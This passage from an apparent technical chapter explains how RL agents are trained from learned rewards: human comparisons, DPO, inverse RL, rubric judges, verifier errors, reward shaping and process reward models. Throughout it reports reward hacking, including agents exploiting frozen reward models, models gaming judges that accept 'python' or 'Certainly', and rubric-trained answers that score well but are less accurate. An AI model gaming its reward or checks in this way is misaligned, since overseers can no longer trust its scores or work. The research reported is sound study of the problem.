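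Comparisons don't fix a zero point for the scores, because adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. The scores therefore need rescaling before they can serve as rewards. Ibarz and colleagues compare them to the Elo ratings of chess players, and a score difference of 1 equals about 174 Elo points. Like Elo, the model assumes that one number can represent the quality of each attempt. If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. People's choices won't fit this pattern if they judge one comparison by price and the next by comfort.

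### The training loop

Annotators usually compare short clips because watching whole attempts takes too long. The reward model scores each step and adds these scores to get the clip's total, so each comparison trains the rewards for every step in both clips. Over many comparisons, the model can learn which situations and actions the preferred clips share, which gives the agent feedback throughout an attempt and not only at the end.

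Christiano and colleagues' procedure runs as follows:

1. The agent makes attempts at the task with its current policy.
2. Software picks pairs of clips from these attempts. Each clip lasts one to two seconds.
3. A person marks one clip as better, calls the pair a tie, or says that the clips can't be compared. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the software discards incomparable pairs.
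4. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far.
5. The policy trains by reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores, and the new policy supplies the clips for the next comparisons.

The reward model makes it practical to train an agent from human comparisons. A person needs 3 to 5 seconds for each comparison, while an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. In these experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and the reward model scored the rest.

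People have to keep making comparisons during training because a reward model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what they have already judged. As the policy changes, it reaches situations that the comparisons didn't cover, and training then reinforces whatever the reward model scores too highly. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, one agent learned to avoid losing points in Pong but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies.

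Ibarz and colleagues tested this more directly by freezing reward models from successful runs and training new agents on them. In three games (Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye), these agents did much worse than agents trained while people kept supplying comparisons. The predicted reward rose while the true game score collapsed. Agents didn't keep exploiting the reward model when it received fresh labels, because annotators could mark down a trick once it began to appear regularly in the clips.

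People's standards also change as the agent improves. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected comparisons while a robot learned to fold shorts. Early on, the annotators mostly judged whether each fold happened. Once the robot folded reliably, they paid more attention to wrinkles and alignment.

### Learning without seeing the true reward

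Christiano and colleagues tested the loop on standard reinforcement-learning tasks whose true reward they hid from the agent. The agent learned only from comparisons, and the researchers then used the hidden reward to measure its performance.

On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward, although their training was less stable. In another experiment, a program replaced the annotators and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these simulated comparisons, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This may be because the reward model also rewards behaviour that usually comes just before a high reward.

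Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. On most of them, the agent did about as well as with the same number of simulated comparisons, or slightly worse. On Q\*bert, it never got past the first level with human labels, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On the racing game Enduro, the agent trained on human comparisons did better than one trained on the true reward. Random exploration rarely overtakes another car, but the annotators favoured any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences between methods mean little.

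Christiano and colleagues also trained behaviours for which no reward function existed. With 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, a one-legged simulated robot learned to do backflips repeatedly and land upright. Nobody had to demonstrate a backflip or define one in code. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made the comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching.

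Comparisons are easier for people to give than scores, and they also made a better training target. On the robot tasks, a reward model trained to predict a clip's exact total reward did much worse than one trained to predict comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the wide variation in the size of rewards, which makes exact values hard to predict.

### Starting from demonstrations

A choice between two clips conveys only about one bit of information, and Ibarz and colleagues estimate that an annotator provides a few hundred bits per hour. Clips of an untrained policy are also hard to rank, because it moves almost at random. Ibarz and colleagues therefore trained the policy by imitation before starting the comparison loop.

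The experiments used nine Atari games and at most 6,800 comparisons per game, 500 at the start and the rest spread over training. The method combining demonstrations with comparisons beat pure imitation on seven of the nine games after about 1,000 comparisons. It was superhuman on Pong and Enduro, which even perfect imitation of a human player could not achieve. The clearest failure was Private Eye, where comparisons made the imitator considerably worse unless the researchers also used the demonstrations to generate labels. Imitation performed poorly on most of these games, so the seven wins are less impressive than the two superhuman results.

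The demonstrations helped most where success required a long, specific sequence of actions. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone produced no progress. Across the experiments, adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

Most of these comparisons came from a program that knew the true score. In separate runs with human annotators, performance was similar in most games but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. People can judge outcomes well but misjudge which steps lead to them. Annotators tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and this backfired because it created places where the agent could collect predicted reward by repeating useless behavior.

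### Steering an agent that imitates everyone

An agent that imitates many people learns all of their habits, including ones its designers don't want. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied a simple case in the Xbox game Bleeding Edge. Players start on an island and run to one of three jump pads, which launch them to different parts of the map. The researchers wanted an agent that always chose the same pad.

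They first trained a policy with 103 million parameters to imitate 9,875 hours of human play from screen images. It reached a jump pad in 56% of attempts. Training it further on 300 selected recordings, 100 for each pad, raised this to 89%, but the agent split its attempts fairly evenly among the three pads, so it went to the chosen one only about a third of the time.

A program then ranked the agent's attempts, with those that reached the chosen pad first, those that reached another pad second, and failures last. Within each group, faster attempts ranked higher. The reward model reused the agent's network to interpret the images, and after about 100 comparisons it predicted over 90% of preferences on new attempts. A reward model that started from random image features was less accurate at every amount of data. Real annotators would make mistakes, so they would probably need to supply more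 comparisons.

After about a day of play, reinforcement learning on this reward made the agent go to the left pad consistently. The right pad looked equally easy, but the success rate there reached only about 40%. The imitation stage caused this shortfall. Half of the agent's starting points are on the right-hand side of the island, but only 1% of its successful runs to the right pad began there. The agent therefore produced almost no good runs from those points to reinforce, even though the reward model could give them a high reward.

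Jelley and colleagues solved this by adding a stage before reinforcement learning, in which the agent imitated the 20% of recorded attempts that the reward model scored highest. The agent then learned to reach the right pad reliably within the same training budget. The added stage is the rejection-sampling method from outcome training, with a learned reward in place of a verifier.

### Inferring a reward from demonstrations

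Inverse reinforcement learning starts from demonstrations rather than comparisons and searches for a reward that would explain the expert's behaviour. Its advantage over copying the expert's actions is that a reward can apply where those actions don't. For example, a reward for holding the right ticket remains valid after an airline redesigns its website and the recorded clicks stop working.

Demonstrations alone don't determine the reward. A reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour equally good, so it is consistent with anything an expert does. Methods therefore need a further assumption, commonly that an expert produces an attempt with probability proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the attempt's reward. If two attempts differ in reward by 1, the expert is then $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely to produce the better one, which is the same 73% to 27% split as in the Bradley-Terry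 model. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) uses this connection by treating every expert recording as preferred to every negative one and fitting a reward with the Bradley-Terry loss.

The weakness of this approach is that someone still has to perform the task well. Ibarz and colleagues tried something similar by generating extra labels that ranked demonstrations above the agent's early attempts. This helped in the three games where exploration is hardest but hurt in Breakout, where the demonstrators had not used the best strategy, tunneling through the wall and bouncing the ball behind it. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) add in *Robometer* that most inverse methods need new expert demonstrations whenever the task changes.

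### Fitting the policy directly

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in 2023, goes from comparisons to a policy without training a separate reward model. It starts from reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, as in GRPO. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^\star(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

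where $\tau$ is an attempt and $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, use the same formula to predict which behaviours a learned robot reward will make more common. DPO uses it in reverse. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^\star(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)} + \beta \log Z.$$

Nobody can compute $Z$, which is a sum over every possible attempt. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and $Z$ cancels when both attempts start from the same request. Substituting the policy in training for $\pi^\star$ turns the reward-model loss into a loss for the policy:

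$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right).$$

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so the predicted preference is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Training then raises the probability of the preferred attempt relative to the rejected one. With $\beta = 0.1$, doubling the preferred attempt's probability and halving the rejected one's raises the predicted preference only to 53%, so a small $\beta$ lets the policy move far from the reference.

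For an agent, $\pi_\theta(A)$ is the product of the probabilities of its actions in the attempt. The derivation is exact only if the same actions always bring the same responses from the environment. If one booking succeeded because a seat happened to be free, DPO still favors the clicks in that attempt, as if they had caused the success. DPO needs no new attempts during training, which saves compute, but a reward model can score attempts that nobody has compared, so it can sometimes train a better policy.

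Both methods can use the same labels, such as those in *TrustRoboReward* (2026), where a model compares two videos of a robot and answers A, B or a tie. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) describes a method related to DPO that adds the preference to the loss for generating a robot's movements. In each situation, the method pushes the policy towards the preferred movement and away from the rejected one. On four two-armed tasks with real robots, including plugging in a USB connector, this worked better than giving the policy the same preference data as a label for "improved" or "unimproved" behaviour.

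### Learned rewards for robots and computers in 2026

Torne and colleagues provide a direct comparison with imitation. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to put a piece of bread and then a can into the correct boxes without dropping either. The 300 starting recordings varied in quality, and some showed drops or the wrong order.

| Training method | Success |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all recordings | 4% |
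| Imitation, with the agent's own successful attempts added | 9% |
| Reward model from 70 overall comparisons | 73% |
| Reward model from 350 overall comparisons | 79% |
| Reward model from 70 pairs, each judged on five criteria | 84% |

The agents in the last three rows were trained on good and bad attempts alike, using the ordinary imitation loss rather than a policy gradient. The policy received the reward model's scores as an extra input, and at test time the researchers set that input to high scores. The imitation agent had no scores to distinguish the drops from the careful placements, so part of its poor result reflects the mixed data. The difference between 79% and 84% is too small to mean much with three runs per method.

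Separate criteria mattered more when good qualities appeared in different recordings. In another simulated task, the robot had to place a nut on the right-hand peg quickly, but the only fast recordings used the left-hand peg. On a measure that combines success and speed, imitation scored 0.71 and overall comparisons scored about the same, from 0.67 to 0.73. Judging speed and choice of peg separately raised the score to 1.19. When real robots served toast, annotators could find it hard to choose the better attempt overall, because one might use the robot's fingers instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another used the spatula but dropped the toast. Across four tasks with real robots, separate criteria improved performance by an average of 38 percentage points over the next-best method.

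Liang and colleagues built a reward model, Robometer, that works on new tasks without new human labels. It is a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters, trained on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, along with videos of people. Software generated the comparisons. It ranked successful recordings above failed ones at the same task, recordings that match the instruction above those that don't, and videos that run forward above those that partly rewind. The model also learns to estimate progress in each frame. In unfamiliar scenes, its ranking of attempts had a correlation of 0.31 with the true ranking when it trained on progress alone. Adding comparisons raised this to 0.54, and including failed recordings raised it to 0.64.

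The researchers then used Robometer to improve π0, a robot policy that had learned from demonstrations. Success on a single-stage task rose from 20% to 85% in at most 45 minutes of practice, and on a two-stage task from 20% to 70%. A person only had to reset the scene between attempts. With RoboReward, a competing reward model, the policy reached 55% and 20%, partly because RoboReward often gave the maximum reward for picking up the wrong object. Each result comes from 20 trials, so the percentages are rough, but a rise from 4 successes to 17 is too large to be luck. The starting policy was a generalist, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether 45 minutes of new demonstrations would have helped as much. Robometer's reward can also be exploited, since in Luo and colleagues' experiments, training on it increased openings of both the correct drawer and the wrong one.

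*PRO-CUA* (2026) describes imitating successful attempts as the prevailing way to train agents that use computers. This requires deciding which attempts succeeded, and writing a checking program for every task is slow. In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to judge success from the user's instruction and a video of the screen. Its training labels mark success or failure and don't compare attempts. Public collections contain few failures, so the researchers also created examples of failure by pairing successful recordings with plausible instructions that the recordings don't fulfil. The model judged 84.7% of test attempts correctly, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2.

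A judge that is right 85% of the time about both successes and failures may be accurate enough to filter a competent agent's attempts, but it is a problem for a weak agent. If the agent succeeds in 10 of 100 attempts, the judge would accept 8 or 9 of the successes and 13 or 14 of the failures, so most of the attempts the agent then imitated would be failures.

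## How is an attempt graded when no test can check it?

A reward model fitted to human comparisons can score a holiday itinerary, but a single number doesn't show which part is bad. A rubric splits the judgment into written criteria, such as "every connection leaves at least an hour to change trains", and gives each one a weight. A language model, called the judge, then scores the attempt on each criterion.

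If criterion $k$ has weight $w_k$ and the judge gives it a score $s_k$ between 0 and 1, the reward is the weighted average

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Suppose a doctor asks an agent for a report comparing two blood-thinning drugs for patients with kidney disease, and the agent makes two attempts.

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the risk of bleeding | 3 | 1 | 1 |
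| Gives the correct dose for kidney patients | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Explains where the trials disagree | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Compares the cost | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cites a source for each claim | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Report A earns 8/10 and report B earns 6/10, but report A recommends ten times the safe dose. If GRPO compares these two attempts, A gets an advantage of +1 and B gets −1, so training makes reports like A more likely.

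Report B outscores A only if the dose criterion has a weight above 4, and even with a weight of 5, the dangerous report A would still score 8/13 ≈ 0.62. A penalty works better. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) follows the convention of HealthBench, a public set of medical questions with rubrics, which allows negative weights for harmful content and divides by the sum of the positive weights only. Adding the criterion "recommends a dangerous dose" with a weight of −8 would lower report A's score to (8 − 8)/10 = 0. The penalty works only if whoever writes the rubric foresees the error.

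Despite this risk, partial credit gives GRPO more groups to learn from. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rewrite questions as search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four weighted criteria, each scored 0, 1 or 2, and combined the rubric score with an automatic measure of whether the search found the answer. The combined rewards varied within 44% of groups, compared with 6.5% for a pass/fail reward.

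### Where the criteria come from

Experts can't write a separate rubric for each of thousands of training tasks, so researchers often have a language model write them. Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) write in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* that the model tends to produce generic criteria, like clarity and coherence, if it does no research first. Two recent systems therefore gather evidence before writing rubrics. Both train agents that search for sources and write long reports.

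*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from a topic rather than a question. A model splits the topic into a tree of about 55 increasingly narrow subquestions, retrieving documents for each. It then writes one broad research question that covers the tree and about seven weighted grading criteria, drawn mostly from the narrowest subquestions. A second model checks that the documents support the criteria and that the question asks for what the criteria reward. During training, a judge scores the answer from 0 to 4 on each criterion. The weighted average makes up half the reward, and the rest depends on format, citations and use of search.

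In DR-Rubric, a system by Mei and colleagues, a model takes an existing question, searches for relevant facts and common mistakes, then writes yes/no criteria. The reward is the fraction of criteria that the report meets, so stating a dangerous dose would lower a report's reward no more than omitting a price.

Both systems started as Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and were trained first by imitation and then with rubric rewards. The table gives their scores on two public tests of research reports. The original model's scores differ so much between the two papers that only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

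| System and test | Original model | After imitation | After rubric rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRubric, ResearchQA | 46.3 | 64.8 | 75.2 |
| DeepRubric, DeepResearch Bench | 18.2 | 38.0 | 43.6 |
| DR-Rubric with GPT-5 rubrics, ResearchQA | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.7 |
| DR-Rubric with GPT-5 rubrics, DeepResearch Bench | 38.7 | 39.4 | 43.0 |

Rubric rewards helped in every row, but neither paper shows that they beat supervised training on the same tasks. DeepRubric first trained its model to imitate recordings for 200 questions, then used reinforcement learning on 8,864 others. The imitation stage took about 3 GPU-hours, compared with 750 for reinforcement learning, yet it produced well over half of the total gain on both tests.

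DR-Rubric comes closer to a fair comparison. Its model first imitated 1,000 recordings of a larger model working on the prompts later used for reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning then trained this imitator for five more passes over those prompts, so the final model had more training in total. The paper lacks a control in which the imitator gets an equal amount of further supervised training. Another 8-billion-parameter model, which had imitated 16,000 recordings from a different project, scored only 66.7 and 39.8 on the two tests. This suggests that more demonstrations don't necessarily close the gap.

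There is better evidence that rubric quality matters. Zhu and colleagues kept the training questions fixed and changed only the rubrics. After 75 rounds, the average score over three tests was 67.1 with rubrics from the tree, 64.8 with rubrics that a model wrote from the question alone, and 63.3 when that model searched before writing them. They also replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible errors. The tree-based rubrics failed to rank the original above the corrupted version in 46 cases, and the search-based rubrics failed in 99.

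Mei and colleagues also had the model in training write its own rubrics. After three rounds it did better than the GPT-5 version on exams of expert knowledge, but it scored 39.5 on DeepResearch Bench, about the same as imitation alone. When they deliberately continued the process with a 30-billion-parameter model, its average on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 by the fourth round.

### The agent's account and the work itself

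A judge can read a report directly, but when the task is to book a flight, the result is a reservation in the airline's system. The agent's final message, "Your flight is booked", is only an account of the work. A log of the agent's actions and the responses to them is better evidence, but it can still leave out the final state of the system.

Scientific papers by AI agents raise the same problem, because a finished manuscript doesn't prove that the experiments support its claims. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that of 24 systems that automate parts of research, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

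*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of evidence matters by comparing four automatic verifiers with human verdicts. An agent made one attempt at each of 24 investment-banking tasks, which take a banker about five hours each and produce files such as spreadsheets and slides. Two bankers checked the files against 2,464 criteria in total. They agreed on 92.1% of them, and a senior reviewer settled the disagreements. Another 396 criteria came from 24 personal-assistant tasks, such as managing a calendar or messaging contacts.

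| Verifier | Evidence it uses | Wrong verdicts, banking | Wrong verdicts, assistant tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | The agent's log | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from changed files | 10.3% | 21.8% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, opened in a planned series of steps | 18.5% | 19.8% |
| Gandalf | The agent's own workspace and tools | 9.2% | 5.3% |

Gandalf, the grader the researchers built, is an agent that can open files, run code and choose each check based on the results of the last one. A judge that reads the work only once is limited to the material it was given. For example, a spreadsheet cell that shows 102.1 may contain a formula or a number typed in by the agent being graded. The extracted text can look the same in both cases, but Gandalf can inspect the cell and follow the formula to another sheet. It works on a copy of the files and has no permission to change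 the originals, so that it can't alter the work it is grading.

On the banking tasks, Gandalf was only slightly more accurate than grading from extracted text. Its lead was much larger on the assistant tasks, where a criterion often depends on whether a message was sent or an event exists. Extracted documents are poor evidence of that, but the log usually records it, which explains why AutoRubric did nearly as well as Gandalf there at about a fifth of the cost. Agent-as-a-Judge did badly on both sets of tasks, so making the verifier an agent is not enough by itself. All four methods had trouble tracing a value from one banking file to another, with error rates between 14% and 29%.

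The underlying model also matters. With GPT-5.4 on the banking tasks, Gandalf had an F1 score of 0.892 and Archipelago 0.765. F1 combines the share of unmet criteria that a verifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Gandalf also cost about a third as much, $49 against $145 for all 24 tasks. Removing its access to the task's specialised data tools made no measurable difference, perhaps because the workspace already held the data the agent had retrieved.

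Dücker and colleagues trained no agents, so their study offers no comparison with supervised training and can't show whether a more accurate verifier produces a better agent. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that nobody had yet studied this kind of verification in training.

### Cheap judges in training

Some of the direct evidence on judges that read text is reassuring. In their September study, Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial questions, using different judges to supply the rewards. Three expensive frontier models then graded the results. On average, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the inexpensive judge Gemma 4 26B scored 1 point out of 100 lower than one trained with the best judge tested. It achieved 95% of the available improvement, and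 grading cost 98.8% less than with the frontier models.

A judge's agreement with the frontier models did not reliably predict which judge would train the best model. GPT-oss 20B agreed with them more than Grok 4.20 did, but the model it trained scored 0.37 on HealthBench, compared with 0.46 for the model Grok trained. The cheapest judges sometimes produced much worse models. Picking the cheapest judge with at least 80% accuracy achieved only 46% of the available improvement on the full HealthBench test. Training with one weak judge left a 1.7-billion-parameter model scoring well below where it started.

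In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 rounds, they asked three frontier models whether the answers met the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. On medical questions, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% under the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% under the strong one. A typical mistake was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

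The two results conflict less than they appear to. With the weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues' model improved on HealthBench until round 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by round 450. The September runs were planned to last only about 100 rounds, so they may have ended before similar damage appeared, although a round may not involve the same amount of training in both studies. Plesner and colleagues tested existing judges' natural mistakes but did not sort them by kind or test specifically whether models learned to exploit them.

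### Random and systematic errors

An error is random if it is equally likely for every good attempt, and equally likely for every bad one. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of good reports and accepts 20% of bad ones, with no pattern to its mistakes. Good reports then earn 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.2. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.7, but good reports still come out ahead. In general,

$$\text{remaining gap} = 1 - \text{false acceptance rate} - \text{false rejection rate}.$$

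When the gap is positive, training still moves the agent in the right direction on average, but more slowly. When the gap is zero, the rewards carry no information, and when it is negative, they favour bad reports.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, April 2026) tested random errors on short programming tasks with real unit tests. With some probability, the researchers reversed the test results for a whole group of attempts. At 20%, which leaves a gap of 0.6, the trained model's average score was within 1 point of the 89.0 it reached with correct rewards. Reversing 10% of the results for individual attempts or tests lowered the score by about 4 points. When a 4-billion-parameter model replaced the unit tests as judge, the best score was 70.4, compared with 90.0 for the real tests.

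A checker's systematic errors depend on something in the attempt, so the agent can learn to trigger or avoid them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in a checker for arithmetic problems. When the checker rejected correct answers in a common format, the models switched format and eventually caught up. Even rejecting all answers in English only delayed learning, because one model began to answer in Chinese.

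Wrongly accepting answers was more harmful. With a correct checker, a model reached 85.6% accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, and when it accepted any answer containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. Accuracy fell further with "python" because those answers contained code followed by an invented output, whereas answers that began with "Certainly" usually still contained sound working.

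The judge's initial error rate can't predict this, because reinforcement learning makes rewarded errors more common. One checker accepted answers that were merely close to correct, and by about round 50 it was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so training stalled. Accepting close answers on only one side of the true value produced fewer errors at first but a worse final result. Using a correct checker in one round out of ten largely rescued the runs that had stalled, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it in every second round.

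Gupta and Joshi find that, across the studies they reviewed, random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that the agent can trigger cause learning to stall or collapse. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

A better judge also can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the strong judge, then had frontier models compare it with the original. Frontier models that graded with the rubric preferred the trained version, but those that judged overall quality without it preferred the original on 78.4% of questions, according to Gupta and Joshi. The trained model's answers were more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant.

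## Does scoring each step work better than scoring the result?

A rubric can show which part of a finished report is bad, but not which of the agent's actions made it bad. GRPO can't show this either, because it gives each attempt a single advantage. A step score (or process reward) gives each action its own number, and a model that produces these scores is called a process reward model. If entering a wrong date scores −0.5 and correcting it scores +0.5, training on even a single attempt can discourage the mistake and reinforce the correction. Step scores also help when all eight attempts at a task fail, because they can distinguish an attempt that reached the payment page from one that never found a flight.

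When each step is scored, an agent can earn a high score without finishing the task. Suppose it earns 0.3 for each page of search results it opens and 1 for buying the right ticket. Opening one page and buying the ticket earns 1.3, but opening five pages and buying nothing earns 1.5. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, ran into this problem when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for progress towards the goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again and again.

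### Rewarding progress without changing the goal

There is a way to reward progress that leaves the best policy unchanged, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) described in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi(s)$, an estimate of how close each situation is to the goal. A step from situation $s$ to situation $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

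where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is at most 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Over an attempt that passes through situations $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the extra rewards add up to

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

In the sum of the extra rewards, every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. If the potential is zero wherever an attempt can end, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$. All attempts from the same starting point get this amount, whatever the agent does, so the policy that was best without the extra rewards is still the best with them.

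For example, a flight booking might have three steps, with $\gamma = 1$ and potentials of 0.2 for the search form, 0.5 for the list of flights and 0.8 for the payment page.

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the search | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| Choose a flight | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Pay, which ends the attempt | 0.8 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Total | | | −0.2 |

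With a reward of 1 for the right ticket, the attempt earns 0.8. An agent that gives up while on the search form earns −0.2. The difference is 1, the same as without the extra rewards. Going in circles no longer raises the total, because returning from the list to the form subtracts the same 0.3 that the next search will add. With a discount below 1, some steps in a loop can still earn a positive reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but looping can't raise the discounted total.

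The condition about endings is easy to break. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states it as the only requirement on the potential in tasks of limited length. If a turn limit stops the agent on the payment page and the software leaves the potential there at 0.8, the agent keeps a reward of 0.6 even though it never made the booking.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of bonus for moving between situations can change the best policy in some tasks. Giving a bonus only once stops the agent from circling back to collect it again, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that it can still change which attempts the agent prefers. For example, a one-time bonus for opening the search results could lead an agent to open them instead of using a more reliable direct link.

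The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a bad potential can slow learning by any amount because it can steer exploration away from useful situations. The standard theorem also assumes a fixed potential, although extensions cover some potentials that change during training. Shaping has no effect on an algorithm that only compares total rewards. In GRPO, all attempts at a task start from the same situation, so shaping would add −0.2 to each attempt's total reward, and subtracting the group average would remove it.

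### Early results from mathematics

Researchers first compared step scores with outcome rewards on mathematics problems, where a written solution is a series of steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter language model at DeepMind on grade-school problems. They trained a process reward model on 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake, and another reward model only on final answers. For every method below, the language model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a vote or a reward model chose one.

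| Training method | How it chose a solution | Wrong answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation, then training on the outcome-trained reward model | Same reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then training on the step-trained reward model | Same reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

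The first two rows compare outcome rewards with imitation of demonstrations. The two methods led to similar numbers of wrong answers, although outcome rewards used 1 to 4 tokens of human input per problem and imitation used hundreds. But outcome rewards left far more faulty reasoning, such as a solution that reached the right number after stating that there are two days in a day.

The last two rows are nearly identical. The outcome-trained reward model had learned to judge steps, and it agreed with the human step labels more often (85%) than with the answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that spotting a wrong step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may not hold outside mathematics, because in mathematics bad steps rarely lead to right answers.

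*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used 800,000 step labels and found that they had a clearer advantage on harder problems. When a process reward model chose among 1,860 solutions per problem, 78% of its choices were correct, compared with 72% for an outcome-trained model and 70% for a majority vote. The two reward models learned from different sets of solutions, so the type of label may not explain the whole gap. The test also covered only choosing solutions. A scorer's mistakes matter more in training, where the model writing the solutions can adapt to them.

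### What step scores cost and how they go wrong

| Source of the scores | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Expert time for every step | Annotators disagree or miss mistakes |
| Success rate of sampled continuations | Many extra partial attempts, and an environment that can restart from any step | Noise, and high scores for mistakes the agent usually repairs |
| Learned value estimates | Finished attempts with known results, and usually another model | Blame falls on the wrong step, or the estimates go out of date |
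| Signals from an already trained model | Little computation, but access to the model's probabilities or activations | The signal reflects something other than progress |

Even expensive human labels contain errors. According to Pisano and Navigli (2026) in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, Lightman and colleagues kept annotators who agreed with reference labels more than 75% of the time, so up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong.

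Sampling continuations scores each step without human labels. The agent is restarted several times from a given step, and the score is the share of continuations that succeed. With eight continuations per step, scoring a 30-step attempt takes 240 further partial attempts. The scores are still noisy, since an estimate of a true 50% success rate would typically be off by about 18 percentage points. A step that enters a wrong date would also score almost as high as one that enters the right date if the agent nearly always fixes the error later. The method is impractical for many agents because it requires returning to an earlier state. A robot can't do this at will, as *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) points out, and an agent can't unsend an email.

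Learned value estimates don't require restarts. A model, like PPO's critic, learns from finished attempts to predict the final result at each step. But a single label for a whole attempt is consistent with many ways of dividing blame among the steps, and *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that scores learned from such labels often fail to locate the error.

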